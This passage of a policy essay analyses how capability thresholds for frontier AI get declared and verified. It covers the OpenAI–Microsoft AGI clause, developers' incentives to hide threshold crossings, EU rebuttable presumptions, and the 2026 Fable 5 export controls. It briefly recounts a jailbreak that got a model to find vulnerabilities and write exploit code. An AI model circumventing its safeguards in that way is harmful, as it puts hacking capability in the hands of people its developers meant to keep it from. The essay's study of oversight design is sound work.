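The best-known two-key rule for an AI capability came from a business deal. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. Willison traces the wording from that point in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI).

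The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. A Reuters commentary from early 2026, *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, questioned whether anyone could measure this without deploying the system in the real world, and said the economic value of many jobs is hard to define.

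Nolan (2025) writes in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that OpenAI alone could originally decide when it had reached AGI. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

A 2023 agreement between the companies reportedly added a financial test. In the account that Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That looked a long way off, since OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. But the test required only the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI could perhaps have used a forecast to argue that it had met the test. The test made some sense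 in a contract about money, since Microsoft would lose its rights only once a large return could at least be expected. It would make a poor safety threshold, because a model can be dangerous without being profitable.

By 2025, Altman believed that OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI under the clause, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Futurism, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could achieve AGI. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, based on one high-performing model.

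The companies added a second key on 28 October 2025. In the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced, OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel would verify it. Three of Microsoft's benefits depended on AGI:

- Its share of OpenAI's revenue would last until the panel verified AGI, although OpenAI would make the payments over a longer period.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
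- Its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusivity of its Azure cloud service for OpenAI's API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the models), would last until AGI.

Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier. Reuters put the revenue share at about 20%, so OpenAI stood to keep about $2 billion more of every $10 billion it earned if the payments ended. Microsoft therefore had an obvious reason for wanting someone else to check OpenAI's declaration.

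Nobody outside knew how the panel would do this. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* criticized the lack of a clear definition of AGI and of any information about the panel's criteria or members. Around the same time, Altman remarked on a podcast that "we built AGI". Neither company seems to have treated this as a declaration under the contract, which illustrates why a trigger needs a formal, signed and dated act. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the October terms still stood, including the contractual definition of AGI, which they did not publish.

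The clause apparently ended on 27 April 2026, six months after the panel's creation. Under the amended terms (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, so the end of the clause is an inference. Willison and The Verge both drew it, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* also describes the phrase about technology progress as an apparent reference to the clause. The inference is strong for the revenue share and the exclusivity, but the announcement doesn't cover the rights to research methods, so a panel verdict might conceivably still affect those.

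As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI never made a formal declaration and the panel never heard a case, so the clause provides no evidence about how well a panel would judge. It does show that two rich companies with strong reasons to get the wording right eventually replaced a capability trigger with a date and a cap. Reuters describes a similar shift in catastrophe bonds, which pay out after disasters such as hurricanes. After one 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what the bond covered, and the industry has since moved towards triggers that anybody can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. A safety law can also use an observable trigger, but it can't simply use a date, because a rule that restricted all models from 2030 would be easy to apply but unrelated to what the models could do.

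### When a declaration costs the developer

The panel guarded against a premature declaration, because declaring would have released OpenAI from its obligations. A safety law usually creates the opposite incentive, because a declaration brings restrictions. A verifier that only checks declarations can't act if the developer doesn't make one.

Suppose again that each body detects 80% of crossings and raises a false alarm in 5% of reviews, and that their errors are independent. The table shows the effect of changing only the developer's honesty.

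| What the developer does | Detects a true crossing | False alarm in one review |
|---|---|---|
| Declares whenever its tests show a crossing | 64% | 0.25% |
| Declares every time, whatever its tests show | 80% | 5% |
| Declares half of the crossings its tests show | 32% | 0.13% |
| Never declares | 0% | 0% |

If the developer is overeager to declare, the verifier in effect decides alone. This is worse than having two honest bodies if false alarms are the main worry, but it is tolerable, and the AGI panel would have been in roughly this position. A reluctant developer does more damage. If it reports only half of what it sees, detection falls from 64% to 32%. Even a perfect verifier would raise that only to 40%, because it would never see the cases the developer didn't report.

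With quarterly reviews, the average wait for a declaration after a crossing would roughly double, from about 1.6 reviews to 3.1. Even the longer wait is optimistic, because it assumes the developer decides afresh each quarter whether to be honest. A developer that hid a crossing in March will probably hide it in June too, if only because declaring it in June would raise questions about March.

There is no good evidence for or against the guess of half. OpenAI has declared its own models to be at Critical for cybersecurity and at High for self-improvement, and both levels carry obligations, so developers do not always stay silent. But OpenAI wrote those obligations and can rewrite them. A legal ban on using its best model for research would be a much heavier burden, so the temptation to stay silent would be stronger.

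A developer can also have reasons to tell one audience that a threshold has been crossed and another that it hasn't. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that a large investment by Amazon in OpenAI could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. If a developer told an investor that its systems had reached some milestone and told a regulator that they were nowhere near a similar one, the regulator would have good reason to ask about the difference. A law could help by requiring developers to file with the verifier any such statement they make to investors.

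### Making silence expensive

One remedy is to fine developers for false statements. A fine deters a developer only if its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it exceeds the gain from lying. If a ban would cost the developer $500 million and the chance that somebody proves the concealment is 10%, the fine has to exceed $5 billion. If the chance is 50%, the fine only has to exceed $1 billion, so better detection can partly substitute for larger fines.

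But a penalty for false statements doesn't cover a developer that says nothing, so the law would have to require a statement. It could, for instance, require a named executive to certify every quarter that the company has run the required measurements and that none met the threshold. If the certificate covered only the results, a company could avoid the penalty by not measuring. Even with both parts, a developer could often defend itself, because the threshold depends on an estimate of how fast it would have progressed without AI. An executive who picks the most convenient estimate within a reasonable range has not clearly lied. Penalties should therefore work better against missing test runs or altered records than against a wrong judgement about whether the threshold was crossed.

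Employees could reveal what the company leaves out. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal framework that would protect them from retaliation when they report credible concerns about severe risks, safety failures or violations of law to regulators or other authorities. An undeclared crossing would fit most clearly under violations of law, if the law required developers to declare crossings. If employees reported half of the findings that a developer suppressed, and the verifier could treat their reports like declarations, detection in the example would recover from 32% to 48%. But employees can't report a crossing that the company's tests missed, and a developer could respond by letting fewer people see the results.

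The blueprint offers only principles here. It calls for "enforceable consequences" when companies fail to meet their obligations and opposes blanket protection from liability, but it sets no amounts. A provision-by-provision critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that the whistleblower and liability provisions both depend on the term "severe risk", which the blueprint does not define. Employees would want to know whether the law covered a report before risking their careers to make it.

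The strongest fix is to let the verifier open a case when the developer hasn't reported a crossing. If the verifier still needs the developer's agreement to confirm the crossing, the developer can refuse, and detection stays at 32% unless embarrassment makes it agree. If the verifier can decide alone, its key is sufficient and the rule no longer requires both.

To restore detection to 64% in the example, the verifier would have to open its own case in two-thirds of the quarters in which the developer declared nothing. False alarms would then rise from 0.13% to about 3.4%, because most declarations would depend on one body's judgement. The law could instead let the verifier open a case when an employee reports a crossing or the developer fails to file a certificate. Those events should be more common after a real crossing than in an ordinary quarter, so the verifier would find more crossings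 than if it investigated the same number of quarters at random.

### Nuclear plants do without the second key

Like an AI developer, the operator of a US nuclear plant has the best evidence and attracts unwelcome attention by making a declaration. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 50* nevertheless relies on the operator to declare an emergency. The operator must be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes after its staff have indications that conditions have exceeded an emergency action level, which is a preset criterion such as a sensor reading. It must also be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring.

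The regulation explicitly states that the first 15 minutes are not a grace period for restoring normal conditions to avoid a declaration. An AI law could copy that sentence almost word for word, which would stop a developer whose model had met a threshold from quietly retraining or restricting it and then reporting that the new version was fine.

No outside body could verify a declaration that quickly, so the emergency response starts without verification. According to *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, the operator classifies the emergency and activates its own response, while state and local authorities decide what the public should do, if anything. A false alarm by the operator therefore doesn't automatically lead to an evacuation. Emergencies are also divided into four classes, from a "notification of unusual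 events" up to a general emergency, so the operator can declare a minor one without setting off the full response.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does its checking before an emergency occurs. The operator and the state and local governments agree on the action levels, which the NRC must then approve. The operator reviews them with those governments every year and needs the NRC's approval to replace the whole scheme. Arguments about what counts as an emergency therefore mostly happen in advance, and during an event the operator has to compare readings with a list.

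This would suit some AI thresholds quite well. A regulator could approve a set of hacking tests and a passing score in advance, then require the developer to declare within two days of any model reaching that score. The developer would still run the tests, but it would have less room to interpret the result. A threshold set at a doubling of pace is harder to handle this way, because the regulator would have to approve a baseline in advance, and any error in the baseline would carry over into the declaration.

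Nuclear operators are probably also easier to keep honest. They must submit an emergency plan to get a licence, so the regulator has leverage before the reactor starts. The action levels draw on monitoring both inside and outside the plant, so an operator that hid a serious release could expect the outside readings to reveal it. If an AI developer hid a faster research programme, there might be no evidence of it outside its offices for months.

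### The second key-holders on offer

OpenAI's June blueprint contains the most detailed proposal for checking a developer's own measurements of recursive self-improvement. CAISI, the federal evaluator, would work with developers, academics, national security agencies and international partners to create methods for measuring it. Developers would share "appropriate" measurements with CAISI, and assessors certified by CAISI would periodically use those methods to evaluate them. The assessors would report their findings to CAISI, which would advise policymakers on whether safeguards were keeping pace.

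These assessors could confirm a crossing if somebody gave them a threshold. They would examine powerful models in internal use, which a test before public release can miss. Because their visits would be periodic, they wouldn't have to wait for the developer to declare a crossing. But OpenAI does not specify what level of self-improvement would count as a crossing, or what would happen if an assessor found one. The word "appropriate" could also let a reluctant developer hold things back.

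CAISI itself would evaluate the most capable models before release, once it had the staff and expertise, and it too could find that a model had passed a capability threshold. It could recommend mitigations but not block deployment, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could deploy without penalty. Developers would have to publish CAISI's findings, including any that a threshold had been crossed, and explain how they had responded.

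The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that the assessor chain could work soon, because neither the measures of self-improvement nor the certified assessors exist yet, and CAISI would develop the methods with the companies it was measuring. It also raises the problem of defining the blueprint's phrase "critical safety incident", noting that a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years after it passed. With only about five frontier laboratories to cover, it suggests, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. That seems right to me, since five clients are few to support a competitive market, though a government body would need the same scarce experts.

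Embedded evaluators, who would work inside the companies, come closest to solving the problem of a developer not declaring a crossing. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them, and Altman said that OpenAI would match this. Besides confirming a declared crossing, such evaluators could notice a doubling that the company had not declared, or see that it had stopped running an inconvenient test. They would need full access, which the laboratories have been slow to give, and freedom to report outside the company. A voluntary commitment also doesn't attach any consequence to their findings, so for now the evaluators are better placed to report evidence than to be a party whose agreement is required.

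The Associated Press reported that the White House accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, provides for an external auditor alongside internal controls and a board committee. An auditor of internal controls would ordinarily check whether a company follows its own procedures, so it could establish that a model went through the required review, but not whether the review reached the right answer. The accord is voluntary, so a company would face no legal penalty for ignoring the auditor's conclusions.

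Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. The blueprint, which takes SB 315 as one of its models, describes this kind of audit as a check on a developer's compliance with safety requirements, including its own safety framework, internal controls and governance, so again the audit covers compliance rather than capability. An auditor could still uncover a missed crossing by finding a test result in the files that should have led to a declaration. But the law would first have to require developers to run the test and declare the result, and an annual audit might find the breach up to a year late.

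## The regulator declares unless the developer rebuts

A developer that says nothing usually avoids the restriction under a two-key rule, but under a rebuttable rule the regulator's declaration stands if the developer says nothing. The developer therefore has a reason to hand over evidence that the regulator would struggle to collect alone.

### Getting the better-informed party to talk

The regulator declares that a model has crossed the threshold based on a signal it can see, such as the amount of computation used to train the model. The developer then has a limited time to argue that its model is an exception, and the regulator accepts or rejects the argument. The developer can ask for another review later, since models and thresholds both change.

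Suppose the signal flags 95% of the models that have crossed the threshold and 30% of those that haven't. If one model in ten has crossed, a regulator relying on the signal alone would be right about only 26% of the models it flagged. But developers know more than the regulator. Suppose a developer whose model hasn't crossed can prove it 80% of the time, and one whose model has crossed can persuade the regulator not to declare a crossing 10% of the time. If every flagged developer files a rebuttal, the procedure detects 85.5% of crossings (95% × 90%) and wrongly declares a crossing for 6% of the models that haven't crossed (30% × 20%). That is about as good as the single competent body in the earlier examples, which managed 80% and 5%, even though the regulator started with only a crude filter.

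Not every developer would file a rebuttal, though. Suppose the duties would cost a developer $10 million and a rebuttal costs $2 million to prepare. A developer with an 80% chance of success expects to save $8 million in duties, so it files. A developer with a 10% chance expects to save only $1 million, so it doesn't file. Its decision gives the regulator some evidence that its case is weak, and detection stays at 95%. But if a declaration brings a ban that costs $500 million, even a developer with a 10% chance expects to save $50 million. Every developer then files, and the regulator has to read the rebuttals to find the bad arguments.

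The burden of rebuttal also determines the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive. Take the developer whose models gained 10 points one year and 20 the next, while it tripled its computing power. A verifier holding a second key might well find too little evidence that AI caused the doubling, and so block the declaration. Under a rebuttable declaration, the regulator would presume that AI caused it, and the developer would have to show from its own records how much of the gain came from the extra computing power. If the records were consistent with both explanations, the restriction would apply.

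None of this helps if the regulator never gets the first signal. If a developer can hide that signal half the time, detection in the example drops from 85.5% to 43%, and a better rebuttal stage can't recover the hidden cases because they never reach it. A faster pace of research inside a company is easy to hide. A law could presume a doubling whenever a developer's published figures show AI leading more than, say, 40% of its research, but the developer would then have a strong reason to stop publishing the figures or to define "leading" more strictly. It may be better to use a signal that leaves traces outside the company, such as chip purchases or electricity use, even if it measures the capability poorly.

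### The EU AI Act, step by step

The EU AI Act uses this design for general-purpose models. Article 51 classes a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Because such capabilities are hard to observe, the Act presumes that any model above the compute threshold of 10^25 operations has them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, explain that the classification applies from the moment a model meets the condition, so no official has to announce it. In effect, the legislature made the declaration in advance, and the Commission hears any objections.

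The European Commission expects a company planning a training run of, say, 3 × 10^25 operations to estimate that figure before the main run starts. Under the current text on the Commission's *Article 52* page, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will meet the condition. The company reports the estimate to two significant figures and describes its method.

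The company must submit any rebuttal with the notification, so it may have to argue about the capabilities of a model it hasn't finished training, or even started to train. The guidelines therefore accept forecasts of benchmark results. They also strongly advise the company to include any other information that bears on the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, number of parameters and training data. A regulator would have trouble getting much of that information from anyone else.

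The company bears the burden of showing that its model is not among the most advanced. It can't rebut the classification by pointing to its safeguards. In the Commission's view, a capable model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards count only towards the company's duty to reduce those risks. The Commission also expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise over time.

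If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it sends the company a draft decision and lets it see the file and respond. It must give reasons whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. Until the Commission accepts the arguments, the company must still assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and attack, and meet its other duties. A slow decision therefore hurts the company more than the public.

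A successful rebuttal isn't final either. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the decision rested on incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

If a company trains a model above the threshold and doesn't report it, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out and can fine the company. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. It then has to justify the designation itself. A company whose model is designated on these grounds can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal. As worded, Article 52 doesn't give this right to a company whose rebuttal of the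 compute presumption failed.

It is unclear whether any provider has tried to rebut the presumption, but there are reasons to expect few attempts. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. To win, a company would usually have to argue that its model lags behind the best, which could hurt sales if customers found out. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a well-known large model's absence from it could reveal that argument even if the file stayed confidential.

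### Compute as a first filter

Many people doubt that training compute is a good signal. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado argues that compute thresholds have no strong technical basis. She cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it will cover more models. At the same time, a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one and get much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. Reasoning models also use much of their compute to answer questions, which a count of training operations leaves out.

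Better algorithms cause a similar problem. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling the training budget about every nine months. After three years, or four doublings, a model that once took 10^25 operations to train would take about 6 × 10^23, far below the threshold.

The same article defends compute thresholds as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" that regulators should update as technology changes. Training compute is easy to forecast, outsiders can check it afterwards, and only well-funded developers can reach the threshold. No capability test has all these advantages. In the EU's procedure, the presumption only has to identify the companies that must explain themselves.

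The right to rebut addresses the complaint that the threshold catches too many models, because a company with a harmless model can say so. It does little about the complaint that the threshold misses some, because no developer will come forward to argue that its own model should have been declared. For a small but dangerous model, the Commission has to rely on its power of designation, where it again knows less than the developer.

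The EU's relative standard makes this worse for some dangers. Suppose a model released this year can break into hospital networks, and by 2028 a small company can train an equally capable one using less compute than the threshold. The new model would not be among the most advanced, but the hospitals might be no safer. A safety law aimed at a particular ability would do better to keep compute as the filter and let developers rebut only by showing that their model lacks that ability.

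### Rebuttals under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act, another EU law, provides better evidence of how companies use such a procedure. It puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose services connect businesses with consumers. A company whose service meets certain quantitative thresholds can still argue that the service isn't an important gateway.

Digital Watch's *European Commission designates six tech companies as gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* reports that in September 2023, after a 45-day review, the Commission designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as gatekeepers for a total of 22 services. Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser also met the thresholds, but their owners persuaded the Commission that they were not gateways. Samsung had received notice that it might be added to the list of gatekeepers, the Library of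 Congress (2023) notes, but it was not designated for any service.

Four other claims were harder to decide, so the Commission opened investigations into them, limited to five months. Silicon UK's *EC Names Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Microsoft Among DMA Gatekeepers* lists these claims as Microsoft's for Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising, and Apple's for iMessage.

Companies do use a rebuttal stage, and the Commission accepted some of their arguments and rejected others. These figures don't give a success rate because they leave out how many of the 22 designations the companies had contested. The Commission decided on 25 of the 29 services within the first 45 days, which shows that a presumption can save a regulator a lot of work.

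The Commission also opened an investigation into Apple's iPadOS, which didn't meet the thresholds. Macfarlanes' *The European Commission designates six gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act* explains that the Commission can designate such a company on qualitative grounds. The Commission had up to 12 months for that investigation, compared with five for the contested presumptions, apparently because it had to make the whole case itself rather than only judge a company's.

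Even the shorter timetable would be slow for AI. Forty-five days plus five months is about six and a half months, and a designated gatekeeper then had another six months to comply. Gmail would change little in that time, but OpenAI issued the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra only 11 weeks after it named GPT-6 Astra a Critical cybersecurity model. A five-month inquiry into whether GPT-6 Astra had crossed a threshold could have ended after it was no longer OpenAI's best model.

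The Commission left the four contested services undesignated while it investigated, so their owners gained from every week of delay. The AI Act avoids this by applying its duties immediately, which works because a careful developer might do what they require anyway. An immediate ban on using the model for research would be much harder on a developer with a good rebuttal, and would probably require a decision within weeks.

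### A US designation without a right of reply

The AI order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 lets an official designate models but gives the developer no formal chance to respond. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting other officials. It is somewhat unclear from the order whether this means setting the threshold, judging individual models, or both, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini reads it as covering individual models.

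A designation has few consequences under the order itself. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. A developer that disagrees with the NSA can stop taking part, which is effective but cruder than rebutting the designation.

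The designation could matter more for export controls, which aren't voluntary. Wilson Sonsini points out that a covered model would be a strong candidate for them. If that happened, a developer would face restrictions partly because of a finding it had little chance to answer. The criteria are classified, the government shares its assessments only "as appropriate", and the order sets no time limits for responses. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, says developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold.

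A rebuttal works only if the developer knows what it has to rebut. But secrecy is also useful, because a developer can't tune its model to pass a test it hasn't seen, and a detailed list of worrying hacking skills would help hackers. The NSA could perhaps keep the tests unpublished but show the full results to a few cleared employees at each company, who could then respond.

The order also relies on developers to start the process by voluntarily submitting their models. A developer that expects an unwelcome designation can choose not to submit its model, much as it could withhold its declaration under a two-key rule.

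### The Fable 5 directive

Ten days later, the government restricted two models without using the order. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

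On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The two sides describe the hours before the order very differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the government had told Anthropic about the jailbreak, that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration then acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). A senior official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of pleading (IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

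A source at Anthropic told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because officials could have spent hours pressing Anthropic about a jailbreak without giving it a finding precise enough to answer.

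Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's written order threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did cite legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies as a power to control emerging technologies and a power to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connects the decision to fears that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. If those fears were part of the reason, evidence about Amazon's jailbreak could not have fully answered the government's concerns.

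Anthropic still made its case in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, saying that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had made this argument to officials before the order arrived, but they maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. A group of nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the White House to lift the restrictions.

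The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Lutnick said the withdrawal followed an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new automated filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often.

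This outcome doesn't settle who was right. Anthropic did fix the jailbreak, as Sacks had demanded, but a company that wants its product back will fix even a minor flaw. The comparison with weaker models is good evidence for Anthropic's side if the tests were sound, but Anthropic ran them itself. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI found its safeguards extraordinarily strong, which could be true even if this jailbreak was dangerous.

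A capability threshold would not have resolved the dispute, which was about whether the public could reach the underlying model's hacking abilities through Fable 5. Nobody denied that the underlying model was very good at hacking, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. Under the EU's approach, both versions would count as capable however good the safeguards were, and Amazon's report would matter only for judging whether Anthropic was doing enough to reduce the risk.

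A rebuttal stage would at least have improved the procedure, and it need not have slowed the government down. There was a case for restricting access first and hearing Anthropic's reply afterwards, because if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, waiting two weeks for the reply would have left a powerful hacking tool open to anybody. But officials would have had to put their reason in writing, and Anthropic would have known what to test and when to expect an answer. A government laboratory with the same prompts could probably have checked Anthropic's claim about weaker models in a few days.

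Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the government's approach as volatile and ad hoc. It noted that OpenAI had also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly because the government had asked it to. Such a request involves no declaration, so the developer has nothing to rebut.

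## Any one of several bodies can declare alone

An any-party trigger lets any one of several bodies declare a crossing, so a crossing goes undeclared only if every one of them misses it or keeps quiet. Under a two-key rule, a developer can block a declaration by staying silent, and a rebuttable rule has no effect if the regulator never acts. But an any-party trigger also lets the most easily alarmed body decide for all the others.

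### Who gets a key and what they must file

If a law bars a developer from using its current model to build the next one as soon as any listed body declares a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development, someone has to decide which bodies to list.

A developer has the best evidence about its own models, and letting it declare that it has crossed the threshold does little harm because the ban falls on the developer itself. Letting it declare that a rival has crossed is much riskier, because it would know little about the rival's internal research and would have a commercial reason to want the rival restricted. The law could instead let it pass evidence about a rival to another body on the list.

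A regulator can demand records and may have to defend its mistakes in court, but ministers can pressure it to stay quiet. Independent evaluators such as METR have the skills, but they mostly get access by invitation, so a developer could stop inviting them after a declaration. A foreign government doesn't depend on the developer or the developer's home regulator, and its intelligence services may notice things that no developer reports. But it would probably see the fewest internal records, and it might want to slow down a competitor. A mix of these bodies is still better than five evaluators who read the same company logs, since those five would tend to miss the same things.

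The law must also specify what a body has to file. If a signature is enough, nobody can block a declaration, but a listed body can also make one carelessly. A stricter law could require the measurements, their dates, the body's estimate of the developer's pace without AI, and the best alternative explanation for the speed-up. Someone then has to review the filing. A reviewer who can reject it as unconvincing holds a second key, so the reviewer should check only that it is complete.

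Finally, the other bodies might have the power to cancel a declaration. If five independent bodies each raise a false alarm in 5% of reviews and nobody can cancel, 22.6% of reviews will have at least one false alarm. If the other four can cancel a declaration by unanimous vote, it stands only when at least one of them declines to cancel it. After the vote, this is a 2-of-5 rule, with false alarms in 2.3% of reviews. A right to cancel can therefore remove most false alarms while still letting one body start the process.

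### The unilateralist's curse

If any member of a well-meaning group can act alone, the group will act too often, because the member with the most optimistic view of the action decides. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates this with the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought them in 1859. One landowner decided that a few would do little harm, and rabbits became one of the country's most hated pests.

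In their model, an action has a true value *V*, which is negative if the action does more harm than good. For an AI trigger, the action is declaring a crossing. Each of *N* bodies estimates *V* with an independent random error and declares if its estimate is above zero. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, a single body declares with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*), and the chance that at least one does is

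P(declaration) = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

Suppose the errors are normally distributed and declaring is truly one standard deviation worse than not declaring. A single body then declares 16% of the time, and at least one of five declares 58% of the time. The table also shows the opposite case, where declaring is one standard deviation better.

| Number of bodies | Somebody declares when it is harmful (*V* = −1) | Somebody declares when it is beneficial (*V* = +1) |
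|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 29% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 40% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 58% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 82% | almost 100% |

Nobody in this model is selfish or biased. The average estimate is accurate, but the highest estimate is usually too high, and it gets higher as the group grows. The problem is worst when the decision is close. If declaring were two standard deviations worse than not declaring, at least one of five bodies would declare only 11% of the time.

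Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem occurs in reverse when any member can block an action, as with vetoes in the UN Security Council. A two-key rule has this problem. If declaring is one standard deviation better than not declaring, the chance that at least one of two bodies refuses is 29%.

Under their proposed principle of conformity, a body that could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to follow this principle. The bodies can share their evidence and reasoning. Each can estimate the value as if it were the most alarmed of the group. Or each can defer to the group even if it still disagrees, for instance by accepting a majority vote.

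The second method can be used to calculate how high each body's bar should be. If harmful and beneficial declarations are equally likely beforehand, and true values have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, each of two bodies should declare only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 instead of zero. With four bodies, the bar should be about 1. That higher bar cuts the chance that any of the four makes a harmful declaration at *V* = −1 from 50% to 9%, while the chance of a beneficial one at *V* = +1 falls only from 99.9% to 94%.

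### When a miss is worse than a false alarm

This reasoning applies to AI even though a missed crossing could be a catastrophe, because *V* already includes the harm from a miss. Greater harm makes a declaration worthwhile at a lower probability of a crossing, but a body can still overestimate that probability.

The three-body example from earlier shows how much the form of conformity matters. Each body detects 80% of crossings and raises a false alarm in 5% of reviews, and one model in ten has crossed. If a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, the expected harm per review is equivalent to 0.32 false alarms under a majority vote and 0.15 if any body can declare alone. The majority vote, which is meant to lift the curse, therefore does about twice as much expected harm here.

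It works better for each body to reason as if it were the most alarmed. In the same example, a body that does this declares alone only if a miss is more than 12.7 times as bad as a false alarm, so it declares when a miss is 30 times as bad but not when it is five times as bad. The principle therefore suits a trigger aimed at catastrophes if the bodies apply it to their estimates, but a majority vote can be badly wrong. The law could help by stating how much weight to give a miss relative to a false alarm, since otherwise each body will use its own view.

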